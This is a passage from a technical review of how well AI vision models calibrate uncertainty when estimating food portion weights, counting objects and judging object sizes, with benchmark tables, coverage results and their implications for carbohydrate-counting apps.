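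The outside photographs came from three sources. ASA24 is a US National Cancer Institute library of studio photographs showing standard portions. ECUSTFD shows whole foods, such as an apple, beside a coin. The Food Portion Benchmark (FPB), from the Kazakh research institute ISSAI, shows Central Asian food, and most of its test photographs are of trays with several items. The table gives the mean absolute error in total weight.

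| Photographs | DINOv2 | Qwen3-VL-32B | gpt-6-luna | Same weight every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition5k, 502 cafeteria dishes | 24.8 g | 60.3 g | 56.5 g | 116.4 g |
| ASA24, 1,000 studio portions | 67.9 g | 72.9 g | 81.6 g | 121.2 g |
| ECUSTFD, 1,429 views of whole foods | 44.7 g | 40.5 g | 37.3 g | 69.2 g |
| FPB, 2,034 photographs, mostly trays | 467.5 g | 248.5 g | 225.6 g | 373.3 g |

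On photographs from the cafeteria it was trained on, DINOv2's error was less than half of Qwen's. On the studio portions and whole foods, the differences between the two models' errors were small enough to be due to chance. On the trays, DINOv2 did worse than guessing the same weight every time.

Even the 24.8 g figure slightly understates the error, because Lian used those 502 dishes to choose between methods. A random split of Nutrition5k understates it more, because Thames and colleagues scanned each plate repeatedly as it filled up, and the split puts near-copies of the same plate in both the training and the test data. Lian found such copies for 84% of the dishes in a randomly drawn test set, where the error was only 19.7 g. Developers who calibrate intervals on near-copies could get margins that are too narrow for plates the model hasn't seen.

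### How the gram scale went wrong

The *scale ratio* is the typical ratio of estimated to true weight. DINOv2's was 1.00 on the randomly drawn cafeteria dishes and 0.14 on the trays, so it would typically have estimated a 500 g meal at about 70 g. The model had learned to relate the amount of visible food to its weight at one camera distance, and the tray photographs were taken from further away and often at an angle. Thames and colleagues had warned that the small set of viewing distances could help an algorithm judge portions. Vinod and Zhu describe the same dependence on training data as a general weakness of learned scale. Lian's preprocessing, which squeezed portrait photographs into a landscape shape, may also have caused some of the failure.

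The coins in ECUSTFD show how wide each scene is, so they can be used to check the effect of framing. When the same object appeared in a scene twice as wide, DINOv2's estimate fell by about a fifth, while Qwen's didn't change. DINOv2's scale ratio on overhead views of these objects was 1.02, but it was close to 1 because of how the photographers happened to frame the food. The scenes were only about half as wide as the cafeteria's, and when Lian shrank the pictures to match, the ratio dropped to 0.47.

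The other failure varied by food, making the estimate too low for white rice (0.36 times its true weight) and too high for saltine crackers (3.8 times). Both foods come from ASA24, whose photographs are taken from overhead, like the cafeteria's. Of its 162 test foods, 30% had a ratio of estimated to true weight below 0.67 and 25% had one above 1.5. One breakfast cereal was estimated at nearly 7 times its true weight. Dividing every estimate by the average ratio of 0.96 left the error essentially unchanged, at 68.4 g.

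These mistakes are large for someone who takes 1 unit of insulin per 10 g of carbohydrate. That person would take only 1.9 units for a cup of rice that requires 5.3. If a helping of saltines with 20 g of carbohydrate were counted as 76 g, they would take 5.6 units too many.

DINOv2 ranked different portions of the same food well, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect order. Counting the pixels that weren't white plate did as well, at 0.90. A model that tracks visible area will therefore pass this test even if it doesn't account for how dense crackers or rice are.

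### Coverage away from the cafeteria

Lian built the intervals from ratios, because a 20 g error matters more for a 50 g snack than for a 500 g meal. For each of the 2,253 training dishes, Lian compared the true weight with the estimate from a copy of the model that hadn't seen the dish, and took the absolute value of log(estimate ÷ true weight). The 2,029th smallest value gave a factor of 1.35, so an estimate of 100 g gets an interval of 74 to 135 g. Lian then trained a larger version of the model on both cafeteria and studio photographs. Its combined errors on both kinds gave a factor of 2.07, which widens the interval for a 100 g estimate to 48 to 207 g.

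| Photographs | Coverage, factor 1.35 | Typical width | Coverage, factor 2.07 | Typical width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition5k, 502 dishes | 89.8% | 101 g | (used for calibration) | |
| Nutrition5k, 498 other dishes | 91.2% | 95 g | 99.2% | 258 g |
| ASA24 | 32.1% | 58 g | 88.7% | 156 g |
| ECUSTFD | 49.3% | 71 g | 91.3% | 199 g |
| FPB | 0.9% | 28 g | 7.0% | 69 g |

The intervals were narrowest where they were most often wrong. Their width is always 0.61 times the estimate (1.35 − 1 ÷ 1.35), so when a model badly underestimates the food's weight, its interval is also narrow in grams. A width of 28 g implies an estimate of about 46 g and an interval of 34 to 62 g, while the median weight in the FPB test photographs was 456 g.

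The factor of 2.07 brought coverage back to about 90% on the studio portions and the whole foods. The whole-food result is a pleasant surprise, since the model had never seen ECUSTFD and no theorem guarantees coverage there. However, the interval on ASA24 became nearly three times as wide. If the same factors applied to a meal with an estimated 50 g of carbohydrate, the insulin dose at 1 unit per 10 g would lie between 3.7 and 6.8 units with a factor of 1.35, and between 2.4 and 10.4 units with 2.07. Intervals in the original cafeteria also became far wider than needed, covering 99.2% of dishes instead of 90%.

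Lian notes that these intervals resemble conformal prediction but lack its strict guarantee, because most of the past errors came from partial copies of the model, whereas the final estimates average five copies, and because photographs of the same food or tray are not exchangeable. Neither flaw explains the large drop in coverage. When Lian recalibrated the intervals using the final cafeteria model's errors on the 502 dishes, coverage was 33.1% on ASA24, 50.7% on ECUSTFD and again 0.9% on FPB. Strict conformal prediction would not have guaranteed coverage on these photographs either, because they are not exchangeable with cafeteria plates.

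Imperfect reference weights are a more serious objection to the ASA24 result. Nobody weighed the portions; Lian computed their weights from US food tables, and two visibly different pieces of angel food cake have the same listed weight. The pictures are also only 160 by 160 pixels. But when Lian kept only the 549 photographs with a single matching entry in the tables, DINOv2's error fell only from 67.9 to 65.3 g. Coverage was worst in FPB, where ISSAI's laboratory did weigh the food.

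Even a modest change of setting can make intervals less reliable. Lian trained another version of the model with FPB's own training photographs and calibrated its intervals on them too. The intervals contained the true weight for only 78.1% of the FPB test photographs. The training photographs mostly show single items, with a median weight of 204 g, while the test photographs mostly show full trays. An app calibrated on single foods could have the same problem with full meals.

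The problem also occurs outside food and photographs. *SteelAgent* (2026) reports 90% conformal intervals for the strength of steel that covered 91.0% of a random test sample, but as little as 37.6% when the test data came from a source the model hadn't seen. The average width of the intervals was nearly the same across the tests.

### Why reweighting past errors is not enough

Reweighting the labelled data can correct intervals for some shifts. Suppose half of a developer's labelled meals are soups, but soups are only 5% of what users eat. The developer can give the soups' errors less weight before taking the high quantile. Tibshirani and colleagues tested this method on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections. On a test sample they had deliberately skewed, ordinary 90% intervals covered 82.2% of the measurements, and reweighting raised coverage to 90.8%.

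To do this, a developer has to know how much more or less common each kind of input is in the new setting. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) points out that in practice this ratio is an estimate. The method also assumes that the relationship between an image and the food's weight stays the same, but a new camera distance changes it. Rice that fills the same area of the frame might weigh 100 g when photographed from 36 cm away and several times as much when photographed from a metre away. Reweighting the cafeteria errors cannot reveal this, because every cafeteria photograph was taken from the same distance.

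### Qwen's stated chance of being right

Lian's prompt also asked Qwen for the probability that its total was within 50 g of the true weight, and told it not to inflate that number. This is a better test of stated confidence than Street's carbohydrate study, where the confidence scores could have referred to the name of the food.

| Photographs | Average stated chance | Share actually within 50 g |
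|---|---|---|
| Nutrition5k | 74.5% | 60.8% |
| ASA24 | 72.5% | 57.8% |
| ECUSTFD | 88.0% | 67.0% |
| FPB | 73.6% | 19.4% |

Qwen was overconfident by about 14 points on the cafeteria and studio photographs and by 54 points on the trays. Subtracting 14 points from every score would correct the first two collections but leave a 40-point gap on the trays. The higher confidence on ECUSTFD may be due to the coin, since the prompt reserved the highest scores for pictures with reliable clues to scale. If so, the coin improved Qwen's estimates less than the scores implied.

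The AUROC ranged from 0.43 to 0.57, so the scores were close to useless for picking out the good answers. Even without any information about the model's errors, a score that simply fell as the estimated weight rose would probably have done better, because a 50 g tolerance is generous for a single cookie and tight for a full tray. As in Street's study, the confidence came before the estimates, which may have made the task harder for Qwen.

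The errors in Qwen's weight estimates were more consistent than DINOv2's, with a scale ratio between 0.69 and 1.10 across all the collections. A factor calibrated on Qwen's errors in one collection might therefore work better on the others than DINOv2's did. This matters for carbohydrate apps because most of them send photographs to general-purpose models such as Qwen. However, Lian calculated intervals only for the DINOv2 models.

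Larger commercial models could also behave differently from the two that Lian tested. *Geometry-Enhanced Portion Estimation for Multimodal LLMs* (Liao and Li, 2026) tested five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 100 Nutrition5k dishes with several foods each. The average error per food ranged from 24.1 g for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 36.2 g for Claude Opus 4.8. Liao and Li also trained a small network on weighed dishes. It took the names and positions of the foods from Gemini and reduced the average error to 16.5 g. They trained a new version of the network for each collection of photographs, so their results don't show whether it would work in a cafeteria that wasn't in its training data.

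### Labelled photographs from the new setting

Training on photographs of weighed food from the place where the model would be used helped most. Adding ASA24 photographs of other foods to the training of Lian's model reduced its error on the test foods from 67.9 to 42.0 g. Adding FPB photographs reduced the error on trays from 467.5 to 161.7 g and raised the scale ratio from 0.14 to 0.82.

Lian ran two checks to find what caused the improvement. A larger network trained only on cafeteria dishes was no better on outside photographs. A model trained on FPB alone did as well on held-out FPB training photographs as one trained on all three collections, so the improvement came from local photographs, and variety in the training data contributed little.

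Corrections based on one dataset can increase error on another. Lian adjusted each of Qwen's estimates using the model's errors on the 20 most similar cafeteria dishes. This cut the cafeteria error from 60.3 to 47.7 g but raised the ASA24 error from 72.9 to 76.2 g.

If the app knows what the food is, a single weighed portion goes a long way. Lian's correction is

corrected estimate = estimate × (true weight ÷ estimated weight of the labelled portion)^0.75

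The power of 0.75 applies only part of the correction, because one photograph is limited evidence. For brown rice, the model estimated 123 g for a portion listed at 167 g. The resulting multiplier, (167 ÷ 123)^0.75 = 1.26, cut the average error on the five other portions from 48.7 to 20.7 g. Over all the test foods, one labelled photograph per food reduced the error from 42.6 to 28.3 g. For cooked white rice, those errors equal about 12 g and 8 g of carbohydrate. A third labelled photograph reduced the error only to 26.7 g, so most of the gain comes from weighing the food once.

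This could suit someone who eats the same few breakfasts, but the gain at home would probably be smaller because all ASA24 photographs of a food share the same plate, camera angle and lighting. A kitchen photograph taken from a different height would bring the framing error back. The correction also applies only to weight. For a mixed dish, the app would still have to estimate how much of the weight is rice, and Qwen recognised only 23% of the listed ingredient names in the cafeteria dishes when it had to choose from a fixed list.

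### Recognising an unfamiliar photograph

An app can also check whether a new photograph resembles anything in its training data. Lian used the original DINOv2 network, before any training on food, to turn each picture into a list of numbers, and measured how similar each new picture was to the closest cafeteria dish. The check flagged any picture whose similarity fell below a threshold, which was set so that 5% of the 502 cafeteria dishes fell below it. It flagged 95.5% of ASA24, 74.2% of ECUSTFD and 97.0% of FPB photographs, but only 1.4% of the 498 other cafeteria dishes. The 1.4% is probably too low, because most of those dishes had near-copies in the training data. New cafeteria dishes without near-copies would trigger more false alarms, perhaps close to the intended 5%.

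Angelopoulos and Bates show that a threshold set by the conformal recipe can limit false alarms just as it limits misses. The threshold doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar pictures the app will catch, and about a quarter of the ECUSTFD photographs went unflagged. The similarity score also can't replace an interval. Within ASA24 it had almost no relation to the size of the error (a rank correlation of −0.08), so an app could use it to detect pictures from outside the cafeteria, but not to learn that its errors were larger for the crackers than for the bread.

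Weighing a few meals is a more direct check. *SteelAgent* suggests tracking coverage as measured results come in, which would quickly reveal a failure as large as the one Lian found on ASA24. If 90% intervals are working, the weights of five or more meals out of ten should fall outside their intervals only about once in 600 attempts. At the 32% coverage Lian found, this would happen 94% of the time. Detecting a smaller drop, from 90% to 80%, would take about a hundred weighed meals.

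## Object counts with a requested 95% interval

Lian's intervals failed on unfamiliar photographs largely because the model couldn't tell how much the food weighed. Counting the lanterns in a picture doesn't require knowing their density or how far away the camera was. If a vision-language model still can't give well-calibrated intervals for counts, missing information about scale isn't the cause.

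When researchers asked models from 2023 and 2024 for 95% intervals on hard counting questions, in most cases the intervals contained the true count less than 25% of the time, even though the central guesses were often close.

### Thirteen questions about photographs of Japan

For *Overconfidence is Key*, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024) built a test called Japanese Uncertain Scenes from 39 private photographs that models could not have seen in training. Some questions ask where a photograph was taken, and others ask for a count. In December 2023, the researchers asked GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, and Google's Gemini Pro Vision six of the counting questions, and requested a 95% interval for each answer. They published the answers to five.

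| Photograph | Correct count | GPT-4V | Gemini Pro Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desserts | 20 to 30 | 0 to 2 | 11 to 17 |
| Pieces of sushi | 201 | 155 to 159 | 155 to 165 |
| Octopuses | 5 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Objects at a shrine | 30 to 35 | 99 to 121 | 37 to 47 |
| Floating lanterns | 23 | 12 to 22 | 15 to 19 |

None of the ten intervals contains the correct count. GPT-4V's interval for the lanterns missed by only one, but both models gave zero-width intervals for the octopuses.

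The same photographs produced different answers when the prompt asked for a mean and a standard deviation. GPT-4V estimated 24 lanterns with a standard deviation of 3, which corresponds to a 95% range of about 18 to 30 and includes the true count of 23. It estimated 36 shrine objects with a standard deviation of 5, or a range of about 26 to 46, which doesn't overlap with the 99 to 121 it gave for the same picture in the other format. The two estimates for the shrine differ by about 74 objects, far more than the width of either range, and a user who asked only once would not have seen the discrepancy.

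Borszukovszki and colleagues took 13 counting questions from this collection and added a third model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. They tested each model on the original photographs and 15 degraded copies of each, made with noise, blur or compression at five strengths, for a total of 208 queries per model. Coverage was mostly below 25%, or about three questions in 13. Degrading the pictures had no clear effect, because the models already did badly on the originals.

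The models' central guesses were close, so this failure is easier to fix than bad counting would be. A model that guesses 250 for a flock of 265 birds needs only a wider interval. The models also rarely declined to answer. One photograph shows a bamboo grove whose trunks are out of sight, so nobody could count the trees. A model that always declined that question would have refused 16 times, once for each version of the picture. Across all 13 questions, GPT-4V refused nine times, Gemini twice and Claude never.

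Some of the test's reference answers are imprecise. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro describe the birds as nearly impossible to count, while Borszukovszki and colleagues give the answer as 250 to 280. The questions are also deliberately hard, and a model whose intervals were calibrated over ordinary photographs could have coverage below 95% on the hardest ones. These weaknesses might explain a coverage of 80%, but hardly one of 25%. A dense flock looks hard to count, so a model should have given a wide range for it.

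GPT-4V appeared less overconfident when it gave percentages than when it gave intervals. Over the whole collection, including the questions about places, its average stated confidence was 63% and it was right 51% of the time. When the prompt asked for a percentage, it declined to count the birds and gave its confidence as 0%. A model that states its confidence tolerably well as a percentage may still give useless intervals, so a developer has to test the format the app will show.

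### Scoring the width and the misses together

Coverage alone doesn't penalise uselessly wide intervals. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, use the interval score, which Winkler proposed in 1972 and which also charges for width:

score = (U − L) + (2 ÷ α) × (distance from the true value to the interval)

L and U are the lower and upper ends of the interval, and α is the accepted miss rate, which is 0.05 for a 95% interval. The distance is zero if the interval contains the true value. Lower scores are better.

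For a flock of 265 birds, an interval of 190 to 210 has a width of 20 and misses the true count by 55, so it scores 20 + 40 × 55 = 2,220. An interval that contains the true count scores only its width, so 150 to 350 scores 200, 0 to 1,000 scores 1,000, and 250 to 280 scores 30.

The factor of 2 ÷ α makes the 95% interval the best one to report, through the same trade-off between penalties that determines the best single carbohydrate figure to report from a range. Raising the upper end by one bird adds one point to the penalty but removes 40 if the true count is above that end. The best upper end therefore leaves a 1 in 40 (2.5%) chance of a higher count, and the best lower end leaves a 2.5% chance of a lower count.

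Suppose a model's estimates are unbiased and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 birds. If it reports a margin of plus or minus 10, it will average about 630 points. A margin of plus or minus 150 averages 300, and the correct 95% margin, plus or minus 59, averages 140. In this example, the interval that is too narrow is penalized more than the one that is too wide, but both score much worse than the correct one.

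Scoring intervals on raw counts gives large groups too much weight. GPT-4V's interval for the sushi scores 1,684 (higher is worse) and its interval for the octopuses scores 160, although the octopus count was wrong by a factor of five and the sushi count by less than a third. Epstein and colleagues avoid this by scoring the logarithms of the counts, so an error of a given factor gets the same penalty at any group size. The score can also improve simply because a model counts better, so a test should report coverage too.

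### Coverage that stalls

If 95% intervals are too narrow, requesting 99% intervals might help. Epstein and colleagues tested this on FermiEval, a benchmark without images. Its 500 test questions come from the Science Olympiad, a school competition, and ask for rough magnitudes, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10 trillion). The models answered with a range between two powers of ten.

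Requesting a higher confidence level barely changed how often the intervals contained the answer. On average, 99% intervals contained it about 65% of the time. The table shows the figures for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, beside the predictions of a simple theory.

| Requested coverage | Theory, with β = 0.65 | GPT-4o-mini's written intervals | Ranges from its token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
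| 90% | 59% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 62% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 64% | 90% |

The theory is what Epstein and colleagues call a "perception tunnel". They assume that the model's knowledge implies a full probability distribution for the answer, but that each reply draws on only a random slice of it. If the slice holds a share β of the probability, and the model correctly reports the central 1 − α of that slice, then

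coverage = β × (1 − α)

With β at 0.65, coverage cannot exceed 65% at any requested level. The predictions are close to the observed figures, but this is weak support because β comes from the observed coverage. It is also weak because any model that ignored the requested level would show flat coverage.

If each reply shows a different slice, as the theory assumes, a developer can correct the interval by asking many times, then taking the 2.5th percentile of the lower ends and the 97.5th percentile of the upper ends. Epstein and colleagues prove that this approaches the correct 95% interval if their assumption holds, but they report no test of it. It might have helped with the shrine photograph, where GPT-4V's two answers were centred on 36 and 110. It would not help a model that counts exactly one octopus every time, just as repeated queries did not improve Claude's estimate of the cheese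 sandwich.

The correction they did test, a version of conformal prediction, moves both ends of every new interval outwards by a margin set from the model's misses on 500 questions with known answers. Coverage rose to almost exactly the requested level for all three commercial models. For 99% intervals, the average interval score fell by 59%, and by 54% for GPT-4o-mini alone.

This correction could give small counts a negative lower end. If the labelled photographs showed that each end had to move out by 60 objects, the bird interval of 190 to 210 would become 130 to 270 and include the true 265, but the lantern interval of 12 to 22 would become −48 to 82. FermiEval avoids this problem because its answers are exponents, so moving an end by one step multiplies or divides the quantity by ten. A counting app could similarly divide the lower end and multiply the upper end by a fixed factor. A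 factor of 1.3 would widen the bird interval to 146 to 273 and the lantern interval to 9 to 29, and both would include the true count.

### Ninety-two per cent on the wrong number

The last column of the table comes from the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini assigned to the possible answers. Epstein and colleagues kept the most likely powers of ten until their probabilities added up to the requested level. This method needs no labelled questions, and it brought coverage much closer to the target. At 90%, though, the interval score worsened from 27.9 to 33.3 because the added width outweighed the gain in coverage.

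Token probabilities look less promising for counts in images. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) found that three small open models often gave wrong integers a probability above 90%. Given a photograph of three baseball players, one of the models, LLaVA-1.5, answered "Four" with a probability of 92%, so a 90% range built from that probability would contain only 4.

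Mann and colleagues argue that the model detected the players correctly, because its attention (the weight it gives to each part of the image) formed three separate clusters. They think the error arose later, when the model turned what it had detected into a word. This is plausible, but one picture is weak evidence for it, especially since their main result is that the shape of the attention has almost no relation to whether an answer is right.

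They also report that repeated sampling partly exposes such errors, because the model switches between "Four" and "Three". It's unclear how often this would work. Their sampling settings keep only the most likely 90% of the probability, so a "Four" at 92% would come up every time unless the words before it changed. On yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present, agreement among ten samples was a clearly better signal than the model's output probability (AUROC of 0.78 to 0.81, compared with 0.53 to 0.55), but it took ten times the computation. Those questions didn't involve counting.

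### Mixed shapes and hidden objects

A useful interval has to be wider for pictures that are harder to count. In *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that mixing kinds of object is enough to make counting harder. They drew plain triangles, squares and circles on a white background, with no overlaps and at most 20 of each. The best of eight models, a version of Qwen, gave the exact count 60% of the time with one kind of shape and 45% with three. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 58% to 30%.

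With only one kind of shape, 60% of Qwen's answers were exactly right, so the abstract's claim that models count "reliably" in this case is generous. Qwen's average error was 4% of the true count. Since 40% of its answers were wrong, the wrong ones were off by about 10% on average, or one or two shapes in 15. When a single number was wrong, a range such as "13 to 17" would usually have included the true count. Telling the model to count the left half, then the right half, and add them up lowered its share of exact answers to 47%.

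A picture can sometimes determine the total count even when some objects are hidden. In *CAPTURE*, Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) used a black box to cover part of each of 924 photographs of objects in regular patterns, and asked for the total including the hidden objects. On the same 100 photographs, people had an average error of 3.8% and GPT-4o had 14.1%. The measure divides the difference between the estimated and true counts by their sum, so 14.1% means being off by a factor of about 1.33, and 3.8% by a factor of about 1.08.

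GPT-4o's error on real photographs was 13.3% without the box and 14.8% with it, so most of the error came from ordinary counting. On simple drawings of dots and squares, where the visible objects were easier to count, the box raised the error from 5.9% to 9.7%.

Pothiraj and colleagues used patterns because a viewer can continue a grid behind the box, whereas nobody can say how many coins a box hides in a random pile. A calibrated model would give a single number or a very narrow range for the grid and a wide range for the pile. If a model widened its interval whenever something was hidden, its interval for the grid would be too wide. The benchmark scores only one number per picture, so it can't distinguish these behaviours. It also assigns the worst possible error, 100%, to a reply without a final number, so a model that declined to guess would score worse than one that guessed badly.

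### Newer models

General-purpose models now count objects fairly well. In *Count Anything at Any Granularity* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro was off by 5.5 objects on average, GPT-5 by 7.8 and Claude 4.5 Opus by 8.9. GeCo, a program built only for counting, was off by 10.8.

The ranking changes if large misses count for more. The root mean square error, which squares each error before averaging, was 27.1 objects for Gemini 3 Pro and 15.0 for GPT-5. For errors that follow a bell curve, this figure is about 1.25 times the average error, but Gemini's was almost five times its average error. Gemini was evidently close on most pictures and very far off on a few. A margin based on its typical error would seem reasonable but be much too narrow for those few pictures.

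Letting a model point at what it counts can strengthen this pattern. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the exact count for 25% of images when asked directly, with an average error of 3.8. When it listed the position of each object, it was exact for 41%, but its average error rose to 7.2. Letting Qwen3-VL-32B tag objects in the picture raised its share of exact counts from 32% to 36% and its average error from 6.1 to 23.3. Both methods gave more exact counts but much larger errors on the remaining images, so a single margin for all images would suit them even less.

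These results don't show whether newer models can write sound intervals for counts, because the benchmarks score single numbers. *UNICBench* (2026) even prompts the model to reply with only a number and never to say that it cannot count. The closest recent evidence comes from tasks without images.

*QuantSightBench* (2026) asked models to forecast quantities with 90% intervals. Coverage was 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 76.4% for Grok 4 and 75.3% for GPT-5.4, and newer models mostly did better than their predecessors. Even the best model's intervals missed the true value about twice as often as they should have, though this is far better than the early counting results.

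In *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026), models had to give a range for how well an algorithm would perform. Claude's ranges contained the actual performance 39.4% of the time, GPT-5's 15.4% and Gemini 3's 13.0%, compared with 36.5% for ranges drawn at random. The models' ranges were 8 to 27 times as wide as the algorithms' true confidence intervals, so they missed because they were badly placed rather than too narrow. A small widening fixes an interval only when the central guess is close, as it often was for the photographs of Japan.

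A proper test on counts would be easy to run. FSC-147, the source of Pothiraj and colleagues' photographs, has 6,146 images in which people have already counted the objects. Asking a model for a 95% interval on 400 of these images would measure a coverage near 95% to within about two percentage points, and 13 questions are too few for that precision.

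## Sizes and weights of everyday objects from a single image

A photograph alone doesn't determine an object's physical size, because that requires knowing how far away the object is, which counting doesn't. Anyone who answers "How tall is this microwave?" from a picture therefore has to rely on other information, usually how tall microwaves tend to be. In *Ill-Posed by Design*, Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026) tested how much vision-language models add to that knowledge by looking at the image. On cluttered real scenes, all 12 models scored lower than a chatbot given only the questions.

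### 10,813 questions about length

Their benchmark, Metric VQA, tests how well models estimate the height, width or depth of an object. Of its 10,813 questions, 10,482 use images from Objectron, a Google collection of video frames that each centre on one object from nine categories, such as bottles, chairs and shoes. The other 331 use 70 photographs of cluttered places such as kitchens and desks. The researchers measured the objects in these photographs with a tape, and the lengths range from 0.8 to 245 cm. Models had to reply with a single number in centimetres, which counted as right if it was within 10% of the true value.

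The 12 models are open-weight and have between 3 and 397 billion parameters. For comparison, ChatGPT 5.5 answered from the question alone, and one person estimated the 331 tape-measured lengths from the photographs. The table shows the share of answers within 10% of the true value.

| | Cluttered scenes, with image | Cluttered scenes, question only | Objectron, with image | Objectron, question only |
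|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 39.3% | | | |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | | 36.9% | | 32.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 30.8% | 24.8% | 43.6% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 30.8% | 20.8% | 38.9% | 22.5% |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 20.9% | 19.0% | 30.3% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.8% | 12.7% | 23.9% | 22.0% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 13.6% | 14.0% | 18.1% | 19.3% |

The pictures did help the two large Qwen models, raising their scores by 6 to 10 points on the cluttered scenes and by 13 to 16 points on Objectron. The 6-point gap between ChatGPT 5.5 and the best vision models doesn't show that pictures are useless, because it compares different models, and ChatGPT evidently knows typical sizes better than the others do. With only 331 questions, some of that gap could also be luck.

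The person's estimates were within 10% of the true size only slightly more often than ChatGPT's, but the person's average error was about a third smaller (6.5 cm compared with 9.5 cm). This would be consistent with the person also starting from typical sizes and using the picture mainly to avoid the largest errors.

### What the models took from the picture

To find out which parts of a picture mattered, Meivar and colleagues altered the cluttered photographs and asked the same questions again.

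The researchers first hid the scene by painting everything except the object grey. Qwen3-VL-235B's score rose slightly, from 31% to 33%, so it can't have been getting much help with scale from the surroundings. But eight of the 12 models did worse without the scene, including Qwen3.5-397B, which fell from 30% to 24%. These results don't support the researchers' suggestion that clutter distracts models at least as often as it informs them. The grey paint may have caused some of these drops, since Qwen3.5-397B got only 5% right when given a plain grey picture, compared with 25% when given no picture.

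Swapping the object had the clearest effect. The question still asked about a microwave, for example, but the image showed only a different object from the same photograph. Qwen3-VL-235B fell from 33% to 11%, and eight of the 12 models got reliably worse. A model that relied only on the word "microwave" would have given the same answer. These models apparently use the picture to identify the object, then base their size estimate largely on what kind of object it is.

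For the zoom test, the researchers enlarged the cut-out object to 1.4 times its size or shrank it to 0.6 times. If a model's answers scaled with apparent size, they would differ between the two versions by a factor of 2.33 (1.4 ÷ 0.6), but no model's answers differed by nearly that much. Enlarging the object left the typical answer unchanged for all 12 models, and shrinking it lowered the typical answer by 17 to 20% for three of the smaller models. Ignoring the zoom is reasonable, because a mug on a grey background is the same mug whether or not it fills the frame. The test therefore shows only that models don't estimate an object's real size directly from its size in the image.

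Perspective could in principle provide information about scale. The researchers bent the straight lines in each photograph with a simulated lens distortion, and only Qwen2.5-VL-7B got reliably worse in both directions of bending, which suggests that the other models weren't using perspective. The distortion was mild, so those models may still have been able to read the perspective. But after training on Objectron improved three of the smaller models by 2 to 12 points on the cluttered scenes, they still showed no sign of using perspective.

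### The spread of a category

If a model bases an estimate on the typical size of objects in a category, the estimate's uncertainty should be the spread of sizes in that category. That spread is close to zero for sheets of A4 paper and large for saucepans.

Suppose saucepans come in three widths with identical proportions, and 20% of those in people's kitchens are 16 cm wide, 60% are 20 cm and 20% are 24 cm. If a model sees one on a bare counter, its best answer is 20 cm. That answer will be exactly right 60% of the time, far above any score in Metric VQA, and the model will give it every time it is asked. But a 90% interval has to run from 16 to 24 cm, because leaving out either end size would reduce coverage to 80%. Capacity varies even more, because it is proportional to the cube of the width. If the middle pan holds 3 litres, the small one holds 1.5 and the large one 5.2.

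The estimate will be most wrong for unusual objects. The model would also answer "20 cm" for a 32 cm catering pan of the same design, and the interval of 16 to 24 cm would not include the true size.

A mug beside the pan, at the same distance from the camera, can help determine the pan's size even if the mug's exact width is unknown. If mugs are 8 to 10 cm wide and the pan looks 2.7 times as wide as the mug, the pan is between 21.6 and 27 cm wide, and only the 24 cm size fits.

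Metric VQA did not collect intervals, but the errors show how wide they would have to be. On the cluttered scenes, 31% of Qwen3.5-397B's answers were within 10% of the true length, but 7.6% were more than double it. An interval that misses 5% of the time on each side would therefore need a lower end below half the estimate, or below 20 cm for an answer of 40 cm. If the logarithms of the model's errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, the 31% figure would imply a 90% interval from the estimate divided by 1.5 to the estimate times 1.5, and only about 0.3% of answers would be more than double the true length. All 12 models gave a number at least 98% of the time, and the share of answers more than double the true length ranged from 3.6% to 23.6%.

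The prompt required a single number, so the study can't show whether the models would have given a wider range for a saucepan than for a sheet of paper. The study also didn't test closed frontier models with images, which they might use better. *QuantiPhy* (2025), a test of size and motion estimates from video, includes closed models such as ChatGPT-5.1. It compares answers with and without the video and concludes that many models behave more like "powerful guessers" than like measurers.

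### Known lengths, depth and second viewpoints

The mug example assumes that the model makes the comparison, but it may not. In Lian's food tests, a coin in the picture seemed to raise Qwen's confidence more than its accuracy. *Metric-Bench* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models the true measurements of several objects in an indoor photograph and asked for the size, position or distance of another. The score is the percentage of answers within a given error tolerance, averaged over ten tolerances from 50% down to 5%. People scored 76.8, GPT-5-mini 37.8 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 34.0, so these two small commercial models extracted far less information from the photographs and references than was available.

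Xi and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for the task. It scored 48.6 with four reference objects, 47.6 with none and 46.9 with five. They describe a small set of references as a consistent improvement, but a one-point gain is very small when the references should remove most of the ambiguity. The training probably taught the model more about typical rooms than about comparing objects.

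Moving the geometry into separate software works well if that software measures accurately. In *Seeing Is Not Measuring*, Grange and Glantz (2026) let a small Qwen model call a detector that draws a three-dimensional box around an object and a calculator that returns the length of the box's longest side. On a similar score from 0 to 1, the model got 0.58 for object size without tools, 0.61 with the best detector and 0.34 with a weaker one. It got 0.97 with the true boxes, so it could use the tools, and the remaining error came from the detected boxes. The longest side of the best detector's boxes was typically 14.3% off, and if every side were too long by that much, the volume would be 49% too large.

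Supplying the camera's specifications as text lowered the same model's score on distances between objects from 0.46 to 0.17. Estimated depth can also be badly wrong. One depth program produced values of up to 10,187 metres for indoor scenes.

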